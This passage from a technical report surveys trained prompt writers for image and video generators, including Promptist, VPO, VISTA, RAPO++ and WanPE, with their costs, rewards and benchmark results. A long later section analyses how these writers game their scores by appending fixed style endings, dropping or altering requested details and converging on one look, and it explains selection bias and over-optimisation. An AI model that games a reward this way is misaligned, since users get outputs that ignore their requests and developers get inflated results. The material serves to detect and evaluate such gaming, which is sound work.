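Stable Diffusion 1.5 is closely related to the generator used in training. On the other three generators, Promptist scored slightly lower than the imitation model it started from, so PPO no longer helped. When changing generators, it therefore makes sense to compare the trained writer with its starting version as well as with plain requests.

Using a new score is harder, because the writer's weights were trained on the old one. Chen and colleagues had to train a separate writer to add attractiveness, and the same training method may not work for every score. When Yun and colleagues trained a writer on HPSv2 with Promptist's PPO settings, it scored lower on HPSv2 than the imitation model did.

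A developer can also combine training with search. In Yun and colleagues' tests, the trained writer generates 16 prompts and the one with the best score is used. At three images per prompt, this takes 48 images per request, a tenth as many as a full RATTPO search. If the score changes, the selection step can use the new one immediately, but the writer keeps producing prompts suited to the old score until it is retrained.

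## Writing prompts for video generators

A video prompt has to describe how a scene changes as well as what is in it. One request in the test set of Zhu and colleagues asks for 30 seconds in which a wandering monk sees thugs harassing a young woman, fights them off with his bamboo flute, accepts her thanks and walks away playing. An image generator could pick one of these moments. A video generator has to show them all in order, and the request says nothing about cuts, camera or most of the sound. A prompt writer might fill the gaps with a plan like this invented one:

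| Time | Action | Camera | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 s | The monk walks along a road and notices the thugs | wide shot, then a cut to his face | footsteps, shouting |
| 7–18 s | He fights them off with the flute | follows him from the side | blows, a cry |
| 18–23 s | The woman thanks him | medium shot of both | her words |
| 23–30 s | He walks away, playing | stays still as he recedes | flute music |

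This creates new ways to fail. If the monk plays the flute before the fight, the story is wrong even though the clip contains every requested person, object and action. The monk also has to look the same after each cut, and the woman has to be the one who speaks her lines.

A prompt writer trained for images can make generated videos worse. In *VPO*, Cheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) used Promptist with the video generator CogVideoX-5B. The benchmark score for showing several requested objects fell from 45.7 to 18.3, and the score for human actions fell from 88.0 to 77.4.

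### The cost of scoring a clip

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every prompt the prompt writer tries. RePrompt used only about 12,000 images. Zhu and colleagues used about 15,000 requests for their reinforcement learning, so scoring finished videos for four prompts per request would have required 60,000 clips, or 250 hours of footage at 15 seconds each, for a single pass through the data. In *RAPO++*, Gao, Ma and colleagues (2025) call this kind of training "prohibitively expensive" for video.

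Developers can reduce computation by rendering clips only for requests that matter, rendering a fixed set once before training, or grading the prompt text without rendering anything.

### Critiquing and re-rendering one request

Running a separate prompt search for each request takes the most computation of any approach. *VISTA* (Long, Wan and colleagues, 2025) does this with two Google models, the vision-language model Gemini 2.5 Flash and the video generator Veo 3.

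1. Gemini turns the request into several scene plans. Each scene has nine fields, including duration, actions, dialogue, camera, sound and mood. The original request also stays in the running, in case planning doesn't help.
2. Veo renders the candidates, and Gemini compares the clips in pairs until one is left. It compares each pair in both orders.
3. Gemini critiques the winning clip for visuals, sound and context. For each of these, one judge gives a balanced assessment, a second looks for flaws and a third combines the two.
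4. Gemini works out whether each problem comes from the prompt or from a limit of the generator, then writes new prompts. Steps 2 to 4 repeat.

Each round uses about 28 new clips and 700,000 tokens, so five rounds take roughly 140 clips for one request.

The table shows how often Gemini preferred VISTA's clip to one from the plain request. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Requests | Round 1, wins and losses | Round 5, wins and losses |
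|---|---|---|
| One scene | 35.5% and 14.4% | 45.9% and 13.9% |
| Several scenes | 37.8% and 9.9% | 46.3% and 11.2% |

The first round, which includes planning and selection but no critique, provides 66% of the final lead (wins minus losses) for single scenes and 79% for several scenes. The four critique rounds add the rest but cost four times as much, so a developer on a budget could stop after planning and picking the best clip.

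Gemini also chose the clips during the search, which probably inflates these figures. In a human test on 50 requests, five annotators preferred VISTA to an earlier self-refinement method in 66.4% of comparisons. For half of those requests, however, the earlier method had a smaller clip budget than VISTA, although Long and colleagues matched the budgets elsewhere.

RAPO++ renders fewer clips and reuses what it finds. It starts with a graph, built from about 2.1 million training captions, that links scenes to the subjects, actions and moods that appear with them. For "a woman representing a funeral", the graph can supply "a black suit". One language model adds such details to the request, a second rewrites the result in the style and length of the training captions, and a third chooses between this version and an ordinary rewrite.

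The generator then renders a clip from the prompt. A vision-language model lists mismatches between the clip and the request, other scorers grade the clip, and a language model revises the prompt using a record of earlier attempts. The best prompts become training examples for the prompt writer, so that future searches start from better prompts.

On a physics benchmark, four rounds of search raised the physical consistency of clips from the generator HunyuanVideo from 0.38 to 0.57, with more than half of the gain coming in the first round. Running several rounds takes about three times as long as a single pass. With the older generator LaVie, a score for whether each subject performs the right action rose from 0.48 to 0.54 with the search alone, to 0.55 with only training on the winners, and to 0.63 with both.

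These results all come from automatic benchmarks, and one of them, VBench, influenced the system's design. Gao and colleagues trained the model that chooses between rewrites on captions covering every VBench category, and labelled the better rewrite using metrics on the rendered videos. RAPO++'s high VBench scores are therefore weaker evidence than its other results. The system still fails at counting, and a request for five parrots often produces some other number, partly because none of the feedback checks the count precisely.

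### Training on scores from finished videos

Xue, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Post-Train Framework for Video Generation*, accepted the cost of rendering. They first trained the generator itself, then froze it and used GRPO to train a prompt writer, following RePrompt's design. The reward has three parts:

- how well the video matches the request
- how attractive the video is, including its lighting, composition and coherence over time
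- whether the prompt has the right format and length

In human comparisons, training the generator improved the overall preference measure by 31%, and adding the prompt writer improved it by another 20%. The prompt writer's gain came from better visuals and motion, while faithfulness to the request stayed about the same. Training the generator had improved faithfulness only modestly, which Xue and colleagues attribute to a scorer that inaccurately judges how well a video matches its text. A scorer with the same weakness would also limit the prompt writer's gains in faithfulness. The paper doesn't report how many videos people compared, so it is unclear how precise the 20% figure is.

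*PhyPrompt* (2026) runs the same kind of loop with less compute by using a smaller generator, CogVideoX-2B. It renders one clip for each of four rewrites of a prompt, and an automatic scorer grades the clips for physical plausibility.

VPO reduces the computation further by using DPO, which can learn from a fixed set of preferred and rejected prompts. The generator renders the clips once, before training begins, whereas GRPO needs new clips as the prompt writer changes.

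The language model, Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, first learns by imitation and then writes four prompts for each of about 10,000 requests. GPT-4o checks every prompt for harmful content, missing details and vague descriptions. If it finds a fault, it writes a corrected version, and the original and corrected prompts form a training pair. Only prompts that pass this check go to the video generator.

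A scorer called VisionReward then grades the clips. As *VisionReward* (2024) explains, a vision-language model answers a series of yes-or-no questions about the video, and the score is a weighted sum of the answers:

$$r(V)=\sum_i w_i x_i$$

In the simplest version, $x_i$ is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The weights $w_i$ come from human preferences, so questions that better predict people's choices get larger weights. Suppose smooth motion has a weight of 0.5, a stable subject 0.8 and a match with the request 1.2. A smooth clip that matches the request but has a distorted subject would score 1.7, and a smooth, stable clip of the wrong thing would score 1.3. A developer can also use the separate answers to see why one clip scored higher.

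VPO pairs two prompts only if their VisionReward scores differ by more than 0.5, which filters out differences that may be due to chance. The text and video checks together produced about 5,000 pairs.

Cheng and colleagues tested the effect of removing the text pairs. The first two columns of figures show GPT-4o's judgements of prompts written for 500 requests, and the last column shows an overall score for videos from CogVideoX-2B.

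| Training | Faithful and safe prompts | Unsafe prompts | Video score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 93.8% | 0.8% | 3.59 |
| Imitation, then video pairs | 93.0% | 2.0% | 3.72 |
| Imitation, then text and video pairs | 94.6% | 0.6% | 3.76 |

Training on video quality alone raised the videos' scores, but it also raised the share of unsafe prompts from 0.8% to 2.0%. That is a difference of only six prompts, but people who rated the finished videos for safety also found this version worse than the one trained by imitation alone. Checking the prompt text therefore revealed a safety problem that the video score did not, and it took far less computation than rendering the videos.

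The video score comes from the same paper as VisionReward, so the human comparison is better evidence of quality. In that comparison, VPO's win rate was 37.5% ahead of plain requests and 14% ahead of CogVideoX's official prompt writer. However, VPO deliberately departs from some requests. When one user described a hospital with exposed wounds and a floor slick with blood, VPO wrote about a calm, sterile ward with caring staff. That change may suit a public service, but not someone making a horror film.

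### Grading only the text

In *From Evaluation to Enhancement*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), from a group that includes the developers of the Kling video generator, removed video from the reward. Their prompt writer receives a first frame and a task, such as finding the way through a maze, and must describe the solution for the generator to animate. A language model grades each prompt on whether it keeps the user's aim, describes the image correctly and solves the task. The reward also includes a score for format.

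They give three reasons for this choice. A correct prompt can get a low score if the generator renders the clip badly, which makes training unstable as well as expensive. A reward that doesn't involve a particular generator should also produce prompts that work with several. And in these tasks, the first frame and the rules largely determine the right answer, so a grader can check it in the text.

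On a visual reasoning benchmark, the generator Wan2.6-Flash scored 32.1 with plain requests, 39.5 with its built-in prompt writer and 52.6 with the new prompt writer. Training the new prompt writer by imitation alone gave a score of 46.0, so the text-only reward added 6.6 points. The new prompt writer also improved the results of two other Wan generators.

The third reason doesn't apply well to ordinary requests. The monk's fight has no single correct plan in the way that a maze has a correct route. A text grader can check that the plan includes the flute and the thugs, but not whether the fight will look convincing or whether the generator will give the monk three hands. A text-only reward can work on films only if the prompt writer learns from another source what makes a good video.

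### WanPE's reversed pairs

WanPE learns this from real footage. Zhu and colleagues, most of them from Alibaba's Wan Team, built its training examples backwards:

1. They cut publicly available and licensed videos into clips of up to 30 seconds and filtered them for visual and motion quality, which left about 1.05 million clips.
2. A captioning model described each clip. The caption begins with a summary, followed by a timed list of shots covering composition, action, lighting, camera movement, transitions, dialogue, music and sound effects. Captions that failed checks for structure, timing or consistency with the video had to be written again.
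3. GPT-5.4 read the caption and wrote a request that a user might have typed to get this clip. It could include only requirements that the caption supports.
4. The prompt writer learned to produce the caption from the request.

A plain summary in step 3 would read like a shortened caption. To get more natural requests, Zhu and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 five examples each time, drawn from 2,000 human-written requests.

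Promptist also worked backwards, but from prompts that people had published. WanPE starts from videos, so its target texts are captions of real clips, like those a video generator learns from. A language model that starts from a request and expands it invents the details and arranges them in its own style, which may be unlike anything in the generator's training data. The captions also record decisions that a film crew made together, such as when the camera moved during a fight.

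Zhu and colleagues express the aim as a probability distribution, given here in the notation used for the objective above:

$$q^{*}(p\mid p_0)=\frac{q_{\text{video}}(p)\,\mathbb{1}[p\in\mathcal{S}(p_0)]}{Z(p_0)}$$

Here $q_{\text{video}}(p)$ is the probability of the text $p$ among captions of real videos. The next term is 1 if $p$ meets every requirement in the request $p_0$ and 0 otherwise, and $Z(p_0)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The ideal prompt writer would choose only among prompts that meet the request and favour those that read like captions of real videos. The reversed pairs mainly teach the model to write like those captions, and reinforcement learning makes it better at meeting the user's requirements.

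For the reinforcement learning, people wrote new requests and watched videos made from the partly trained model's prompts. Requests whose videos were not good enough went into the training set, along with a varied mix of others. The videos did not affect the reward, which is a grade from 0 to 100 given by the language model Qwen3.7-Max. It compares the prompt with the request on nine points, including subjects, actions, dialogue, camera and sound. GRPO then trains the model to favour the prompts with the highest grades for each request.

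One test request has a woman say "You still know to come back" and a man reply "I haven't forgotten our promise." A prompt that gives the man's line to the woman loses marks for the wrong speaker, even though it contains all the right words. Added details do not lower the score as long as they are compatible with the request.

### What film professionals preferred

The test set has 249 requests, and the 60 film professionals compared videos without knowing which system made them. They could choose either video, call both good or call both poor. The score is

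$$S=\frac{\text{wins}+0.5\times\text{both good}}{\text{all valid comparisons}}$$

A system with 40 wins, 20 "both good" verdicts, 25 losses and 15 "both poor" verdicts gets a score of 50, although it won more often than it lost. The score also depends on the opponents, so only scores from the same experiment are comparable.

The table gives scores for clips of 5 to 15 seconds. The first three rows use the video generator from Alibaba's Wan3.0. The last two show complete systems from other companies, with their own prompt writers.

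| System | 5 s | 10 s | 15 s | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan3.0 generator, plain request | 46.1 | 33.6 | 30.6 | 33.8 |
| Wan3.0 generator, 4-billion-parameter WanPE | 48.2 | 41.3 | 44.0 | 43.6 |
| Wan3.0 generator, 397-billion-parameter WanPE | 56.7 | 49.9 | 49.4 | 50.6 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 46.2 | 41.4 | 44.3 | 43.4 |
| MiniMax-H3 | 29.1 | 36.5 | 38.3 | 36.4 |

The largest WanPE raised the score from 33.8 to 50.6. Its benefit grew from 10.7 points for 5-second clips to 18.8 for 15-second clips, probably because a short request leaves more of a longer clip unspecified. The smallest version achieved 58% of the overall gain with about a hundredth of the parameters, so it is more practical for many developers.

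At 30 seconds, plain requests scored 9.4 and WanPE scored 60.2, close to Seedance 2.5 at 59.8. The 50.9-point gain isn't directly comparable with the gains in the table, because this test had only three competitors and the plain request faced two strong ones. Smaller tests at 5 to 15 seconds are a fairer comparison, since they also compared the plain request, WanPE and one outside system. WanPE's gain over the plain request in those tests was between 12 and 20 points, depending on the outside system, so the much larger gain at 30 seconds is probably mostly real.

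However, plain requests are a weak baseline for a generator trained on long captions. A harder test compares WanPE's reversed pairs with forward rewriting, before any reinforcement learning.

| Prompts for the Wan3.0 generator | Expert preference |
|---|---|
| Plain request | 23.1 |
| Forward rewriting by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.5 |
| WanPE's model trained on forward rewrites | 35.2 |
| WanPE's model trained on reversed pairs | 49.9 |

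The forward rewriting used the instruction that Zhu and colleagues had refined through 27 versions, so it was a strong baseline. The last two rows are the most informative because the two models were trained on the same requests with the same settings, and only the target texts differed. The model trained on real captions led by 14.7 points.

This lead could come from the style of the captions or from the filmmaking they describe. Tests on other companies' generators suggest that the filmmaking matters too. Converting WanPE's prompts to those generators' formats removed much of the original style, but WanPE still beat the native prompt writers, by 35.6 to 21.1 on LTX-2.5 and by 41.1 to 35.9 on MiniMax-H3.

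### What the text-only reward added

The last experiment compares the largest WanPE before and after reinforcement learning. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the prompts for consistency with the request, and the film professionals compared the videos.

| Measure | Reversed pairs only | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency score, out of 100 | 75.5 | 97.6 |
| Prompts with a perfect score | 29.7% | 85.5% |
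| Prompts graded as failures | 36.9% | 2.8% |
| Expert preference | 42.7 | 49.7 |

Consistency rose by 22.1 points and preference by 7.0. Consistency is an average grade for a text, while preference is the share of comparisons won against particular opponents, so the ratio of the two gains doesn't show how much of the improvement reached the videos. A 22-point rise in consistency could come from small corrections that hardly show on screen, or from fixing a few serious errors that would ruin a clip.

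Together, the two results show that training on text alone can improve videos. The gains in preference were larger where exact content probably matters most. They were 12.8 points for speech, 15.8 for singing and dance and 19.4 for videos that convey knowledge, but only 0.6 to 2.2 for action, animation, advertising and drama. This pattern suggests that the reward worked by protecting things like dialogue and lyrics, but doesn't prove it, because the professionals gave one overall verdict on each pair rather than rating faithfulness separately.

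The text-based consistency score is also a poor guide to which system makes better videos. Forward rewriting scored 90.7 and the model trained only on reversed pairs scored 75.5, yet the professionals clearly preferred the videos from the reversed-pairs model. The text-only reward helped WanPE because the model had already learned from real footage how to plan a video, and the KL penalty discouraged it from moving far from that starting point.

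Gemini wasn't used in the reward, so the rise in consistency isn't just overfitting to the training judge. But Gemini graded by the same criteria as that judge. In a later benchmark with different criteria, Shao and colleagues gave WanPE 74.9 for faithfulness, compared with 87.9 for a rival method that checks and corrects each prompt.

Alibaba's team developed WanPE and the Wan3.0 generator, wrote the test requests and organised the comparisons. Hiding the systems' names protects against biased votes, but not against a choice of requests that happens to suit the team's own system. This problem is less likely to affect the comparisons between versions of WanPE than the ranking against other companies, because every version used the same generator and the team had less reason to favour any one of them.

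## How the prompt writer games the score, and how to tell

Most of the methods described so far, for both images and video, produce several candidate prompts and favour the highest-scoring ones. This selection alone makes an improvement look bigger than it is, even if the scorer is right on average. A prompt writer can also settle on wording that raises the score but doesn't help the user, or that leaves out part of the request.

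### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose a prompt's score $S$ is its true quality $Q$ plus the scorer's error $E$:

$$S = Q + E$$

Let $Q$ and $E$ be independent, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. A developer tries 16 prompts and keeps the one with the highest score. The expected maximum of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.77, so the highest score is on average 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.5 above the mean.

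Only half of that is real, because with equal spreads quality and error contribute equally to a high score on average. In general, the expected true quality of a prompt with score $S$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid S]=\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_E^2}\,S$$

where $\sigma_Q$ and $\sigma_E$ are the standard deviations of quality and error. With equal spreads the fraction is 1/2, so the winner's true quality is 1.25. The winner is still better than an average prompt, so the selection was worth doing, but a developer who reports a gain of 2.5 has doubled the real one.

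If the errors vary twice as much as the quality does, only a fifth of the gain is real. Prompt writing may often be closer to this case, because the candidates are all versions of one request for one generator and may differ little in quality. Hu and colleagues found that judges agree with people less often when both images come from the same generator, which is consistent with smaller differences in quality.

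The error has two sources: a lucky noise sample and a lasting bias in the scorer. The developer can detect a lucky sample by rendering the winning prompt again with new noise. Only a different scorer or a person can reveal the bias, because a scorer that overrates digital paintings, for example, will overrate the new ones too.

When errors are normally distributed, searching through more prompts still improves true quality. The highest-scoring of 160 prompts has, on average, a score of 3.8 and a true quality of 1.9, so the score overstates quality by more than it does in a smaller search, but true quality is also higher. More searching may stop helping when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution.

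To imitate heavy tails in a simple way, suppose that 2% of prompts contain a phrase that adds 10 units to the score without changing the true quality.

| Scorer's errors | Prompts tried | Winner's score | Winner's true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 16 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Normal | 160 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| Normal, plus 10 for 2% of prompts | 16 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| Normal, plus 10 for 2% of prompts | 160 | 10.8 | 0.6 |

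The chance that at least one prompt contains the phrase is 28% among 16 prompts and 96% among 160. A prompt with the phrase scores higher than nearly all the prompts without it, although on average it is no better. Searching 160 prompts instead of 16 therefore more than doubles the score but reduces the real gain by a third.

Training can make this worse, because a trained prompt writer that has found the phrase once can add it to every later request, while a search has to find it again each time.

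### Measuring how hard a method pushes

The harder a method selects for a high score, the further its chosen prompts move from those the prompt writer would normally produce. The usual measure of this distance is the KL divergence, the same quantity that a KL penalty charges for. When a program draws $N$ prompts and keeps the best, it is

$$D=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

with the natural logarithm. To see why, take a prompt that outscores a share $u$ of everything the writer might produce. It is $Nu^{N-1}$ times as likely to be the winner as it is to turn up in a single draw. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over all possible winners gives the formula.

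The distance is 0 for a single prompt, 1.84 for the best of 16 and 4.08 for the best of 160, so ten times as many images slightly more than doubles it. The formula assumes independent draws and no tied scores. It fits plain paraphrasing fairly well but not RATTPO, whose later prompts depend on the scores of earlier ones. For a trained prompt writer, a developer can estimate the distance directly by comparing the probabilities that the trained and starting versions give to the same prompts.

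The best-known study of what happens as this distance grows is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, which is about language models. True quality is normally unknown, so they used a large reward model as a substitute for human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and then optimised text against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising. The large model's scores rose at first, then levelled off, and with enough optimisation they fell. For best-of-N selection, a simple curve described the real gain:

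$$\text{gain}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D}$$

Here $\alpha$ describes how fast quality improves at the start, and $\beta$ how fast the scorer's errors offset that improvement. The gain peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$, and further optimisation reduces it. A developer can't know $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in advance, because estimating them requires a measure closer to true quality than the reward is.

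Image systems show similar patterns. When Hong and colleagues trained a generator on HPS, the scores began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. Chen and colleagues kept the generator frozen and trained only the prompt writer, but stopped after six rounds because image quality and attractiveness had started to fall. Freezing the generator therefore doesn't prevent over-optimisation, though it limits the forms that over-optimisation can take.

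### What a prompt writer can change

Although it cannot alter the generator's weights, the prompt writer still has several ways to raise a score.

The easiest way to game the score is to add style words, as Promptist did for the rabbit in a space suit. Hao and colleagues show that it appends much the same list, including "digital painting" and "concept art", to both "Cats dancing in a space club" and "The roof is wet from the rain".

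A prompt writer can also drop or change what the user asked for. Kim and colleagues give an extreme example from PAG. The request was "a huddle of astronauts dissecting a minion from despicable me", and the rewrite consisted only of style terms and two artists' names. Promptist's reward was lower for the rewrite (−3.40) than for the plain request (−0.43), because losing the whole subject reduces even CLIP similarity.

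Smaller changes to the request are more likely to go undetected. In another of Kim and colleagues' examples, both PAG and Promptist changed a Halloween witch girl "making witchcraft" to one "making witches". The ImageReward score, which neither had trained on, still rose from −0.25 to 0.75 for PAG and to 0.31 for Promptist. *From Structural Feedback to Prompt Policies* (Ye, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tiger that has the wrong coat colour or lacks the requested crown but may still count as a good match overall.

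Longer prompts give the writer more room for details that raise the score, and the user's words become a smaller part of the text. Length is an ambiguous sign of gaming, though, because a generator trained on long captions needs long prompts.

Finally, the prompt writer can converge on one look, and a user who sees one picture at a time may never notice that other users' pictures look the same. Yun and colleagues applied Promptist's method with ImageReward as the reward and measured the variety of 16 prompts written for the same request. Variety fell from 0.14 for the imitation model to 0.02 after reinforcement learning, and to 0.03 when HPSv2 was the reward. Retraining the generator can have a similar effect. In the same paper, a generator trained on the aesthetic score for pictures of animals converged on similar styles, while PAG reached a competitive aesthetic score with more varied images.

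All of these changes can be legitimate. The user might have added the same style words, and a short request needs extra detail. Three published comparisons help show whether the higher scores came with better images.

### Adding the same endings to every request

Yun and colleagues tested whether Promptist's repetitive endings alone could explain its scores. They used a fixed rule, without a language model, to append the most common endings to requests of about five words. They then compared this rule with Promptist on four generators that Promptist had not trained with, using Promptist's own training reward as the score.

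| Generator | Promptist | Its commonest endings, added by rule |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| SSD-1B | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The rule scored higher than Promptist in every row, but some gaps are within the variation between runs, especially on Stable Diffusion 3, so it is safer to say that the rule matched or beat Promptist. Adapting the endings to each request gave Promptist no measurable benefit.

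This means that a system can earn the reward while ignoring the request, so a high reward is no evidence that the prompt writer has understood the user. The images may still have been good, since a good ending to the prompt might improve almost any picture.

Hao and colleagues had also tested fixed endings, with the opposite result. On COCO captions, their six groups of popular tags scored between −0.41 and −0.20, compared with 0.10 for Promptist. The results probably differ because Hao and colleagues combined common tags from human prompts at random, while Yun and colleagues copied endings that reinforcement learning had already selected for this reward. Training seems to have found some effective endings, which a simple rule could then apply equally well.

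The result also depends on the reward and the requests. When Yun and colleagues trained with ImageReward and tested on COCO captions, Promptist's method scored 0.70 and the fixed endings 0.59. ImageReward takes the request into account throughout its range, whereas Promptist's reward gives no extra credit for relevance above a certain level. That may be why the fixed endings scored lower, though one comparison isn't enough to establish it.

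### Better-looking images that match less well

The fixed-ending test uses the training reward, so it can't detect a loss that this reward doesn't measure. Kim and colleagues provide an outside measure. They used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a general vision-language model from Google, to give each image an overall grade and separate grades for accuracy to the prompt, originality, visual quality, consistency and emotional effect.

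The table shows results on 64 requests from Lexica. "Random style words" means adding three of 15 popular terms, such as "octane render". The averages in the table are this report's own calculation from the five separate grades.

| | Plain request | Promptist | PAG | Random style words | RATTPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 67.9 | 60.5 | 57.7 | 68.4 | 75.1 |
| Visual quality | 80.1 | 85.3 | 84.7 | 83.8 | 86.0 |
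| Average of the five grades | 72.9 | 73.1 | 71.9 | 75.0 | 80.0 |
| Overall grade | 72.5 | 85.8 | 85.2 | 88.4 | 89.7 |

Promptist raised visual quality by 5.2 points and lowered accuracy by 7.3. On 256 requests from DiffusionDB, visual quality also rose, from 81.2 to 86.4, and accuracy fell from 69.0 to 59.1. Both drops in accuracy are much larger than the variation between runs. Promptist was not trained on the grader that produced these scores, so the rise in visual quality suggests that its images are more attractive, and not just scoring higher on the LAION aesthetic predictor.

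The true loss of accuracy may even be larger than reported. Kim and colleagues generated 16 prompts with each trained writer and reported the best result. Accuracy fell even though they probably picked that result by the overall grade, which should have favoured accurate images.

Style words alone probably don't explain the loss of accuracy. Adding random style words left accuracy at about the level of the plain request and still raised visual quality by 3.7 points. But that method had an advantage, because the program chose from 160 candidates instead of 16. The trained writers may have lost accuracy by changing the request, as with the witch, or by adding endings that affected the content of the picture.

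The last two rows seem to show the selection effect described at the start of this section. For the plain request, which involved no selection, the overall grade is almost equal to the average of the five separate grades. For Promptist the overall grade is 12.7 points higher than that average, and for the other methods it is 10 to 13 points higher. Choosing the image with the best overall grade also favours images whose overall grade is too generous, and the separate grades don't fully share that error. Selection is therefore the most likely explanation, although Gemini may also weigh the five qualities differently from a simple average. Promptist's improvement over the plain request was 13.3 points by the overall grade but 0.2 points by the average of the separate grades.

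RATTPO improved both accuracy and visual quality, but it searched for prompts that this same grader scored highly, so an outside test needs to confirm the gain. The result at least suggests that a search that takes accuracy into account doesn't have to sacrifice it for visual quality.

### Four older rewriters and the facts they lost

Gemini gives one accuracy grade for the whole image. Liu and colleagues instead used DSG's questions to measure faithfulness fact by fact when they compared TARA with earlier methods, including the trained rewriters Promptist, NeuroPrompts, BeautifulPrompt and TIPO. In the table, the aesthetic score is an average over the four generators, and the other columns show semantic accuracy.

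| Prompt writer | Aesthetic score | SD 1.5 | SD 2.1 | Flux-dev | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 5.51 | 61.7% | 65.1% | 74.5% | 71.7% |
| Promptist | 6.06 | 55.0% | 61.3% | 71.5% | 70.7% |
| NeuroPrompts | 6.23 | 50.2% | 59.0% | 69.8% | 70.6% |
| TIPO | 5.66 | 54.2% | 52.2% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| BeautifulPrompt | 6.20 | 38.2% | 40.1% | 44.9% | 45.6% |

All four prompt writers raised the aesthetic score and lowered semantic accuracy on every generator. By aesthetic score alone, BeautifulPrompt ranked second, just behind NeuroPrompts. But on Stable Diffusion 1.5, its images got more than a third fewer of the requested facts right than images from plain requests.

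The size of the loss depends on the generator. Promptist lost 6.7 points on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 3.8 on version 2.1, 3.0 on Flux-dev and only 1.0 on Janus-Pro, which is within the variation between runs. It still gained 0.55 in aesthetic score on Janus-Pro. NeuroPrompts followed the same pattern. Newer generators have stronger language components, so they may be better at drawing the requested scene despite a long list of style words. But BeautifulPrompt lost between 23 and 30 points on all four generators. Its prompts had probably dropped or changed the requested content, and a better generator will only follow such a prompt more closely.

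The type of request also matters. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Promptist's accuracy fell from 60.3% to 48.3% for descriptions of human poses and from 51.2% to 42.1% for requests that specify how many objects to show. It rose from 60.4% to 65.1% for a set of requests about relations between objects. An average over many kinds of request can hide both the losses and the gain.

This evidence is limited because a single vision-language judge produced all the accuracy figures in the table. Neither the four extra judges that Liu and colleagues used to check TARA nor their human raters scored the older rewriters. But the gate that favours TARA does not affect the comparison between Promptist and the plain request. CLIP similarity, a separate measure, was also lower for all four rewriters than for plain requests on every generator. Gemini's grades show the same pattern, so the loss of faithfulness on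 older generators is probably real.

### What people preferred, and what they were asked

Annotators generally preferred images made from Promptist's prompts to those made from plain requests, which could be taken as evidence against gaming. Hao and colleagues generated two images from each version of the prompt and had the annotators rank the two groups "in preference order".

According to the paper's text, the annotators ranked the images by preference, but according to the results caption, they judged which images were "more aesthetically pleasing". The paper reports no separate question about faithfulness, so the ratings support Gemini's grades for visual quality but can't show whether the annotators would have minded a missing detail.

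Asking annotators about the two qualities separately gives more information. Ye and colleagues did this with 15 annotators, who compared Promptist with StruPO. StruPO is a prompt writer that edits the request by deleting, moving and inserting words, and its reward includes checks on the requested objects and relations.

| Question, on Lexica requests | StruPO better | Equal | Promptist better |
|---|---|---|---|
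| Which image is more attractive? | 54% | 22% | 24% |
| Which image is more consistent with the request? | 36% | 37% | 27% |

StruPO won on both questions, so in this comparison the more faithful prompt writer also produced the more attractive images. Its lead in faithfulness was modest, and people often saw no difference. The test doesn't show how much Promptist loses relative to the plain request, since nobody compared Promptist's images with images from the plain request.

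TARA's images had almost the same average aesthetic score as those from plain requests but got more of the facts right. In Liu and colleagues' human test, raters preferred TARA's images overall in 58% of cases with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the plain request's in 24%. With Flux-dev, the figures were 54% and 26%. So when images are about equally attractive, people tend to prefer the one that matches the request. None of these studies measured how much faithfulness people would give up for a more beautiful picture.

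### When a trade-off counts as gaming

Some users want beauty more than literal accuracy. Someone looking for a desktop background may not care whether the picture has three birds or four. People who write prompts by hand also trade accuracy for beauty. On DiffusionDB, human-engineered prompts raised the aesthetic score by 0.40, about half as much as Promptist did, and lowered CLIP similarity by as much as Promptist did.

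Style words aren't suspicious in themselves. *Best Prompts for Text-to-Image Models and How to Find Them* (Pavlichenko, Zhdanov and Ustalov, 2022) used human judgements to find the best keyword combinations, because beauty is hard to measure automatically. If people choose keywords by looking at the resulting pictures, those keywords aren't being chosen because of an error in an automatic scorer.

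A loss of faithfulness is a trade-off if the developer chose it knowingly and users would accept it. It is gaming if the reward is supposed to protect faithfulness but barely falls when faithfulness is lost. The same rewrite can be either, depending on the request. A user who asks for an "Anthropomorphic mushroom" leaves nearly everything open, so a joyful character in a magical forest is a reasonable answer. Moving a "low light photo" to a bright dusk is unreasonable because the user specified the light.

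Promptist's reward formula trades relevance for attractiveness, which is an open design choice. But Hao and colleagues also describe the aim as making images more attractive "while preserving the original user intentions", and CLIP similarity is a poor check on whether those intentions are preserved.

In Liu and colleagues' tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, Promptist's images gained 0.69 in aesthetic score and lost about 0.012 in CLIP similarity, while the share of correct facts fell by 6.7 points. A CLIP loss of that size lowers Promptist's reward by roughly 0.25, so the reward would still rise by more than 0.4 overall. This estimate is rough because it applies the formula to averages and the two papers may use different versions of CLIP. Still, the penalty is too small to make an optimiser keep the facts. Judged by its developers' own aim, Promptist therefore shows a mild form of gaming on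 older generators, alongside a real gain in attractiveness.

Unlike Promptist's users, the people who wrote DiffusionDB's prompts chose the style words themselves and could remove them if the picture came out wrong. Someone using a product with a hidden prompt writer hasn't chosen the added style and may not know where it came from. Showing the rewritten prompt, or offering a version without the added style, would let users decide whether to accept some of these losses.

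### Warning signs

Each of the signs below can have a harmless cause, so none of them alone proves that a prompt writer is gaming the score. Seeing several together is a good reason to stop the optimisation and look at the images.

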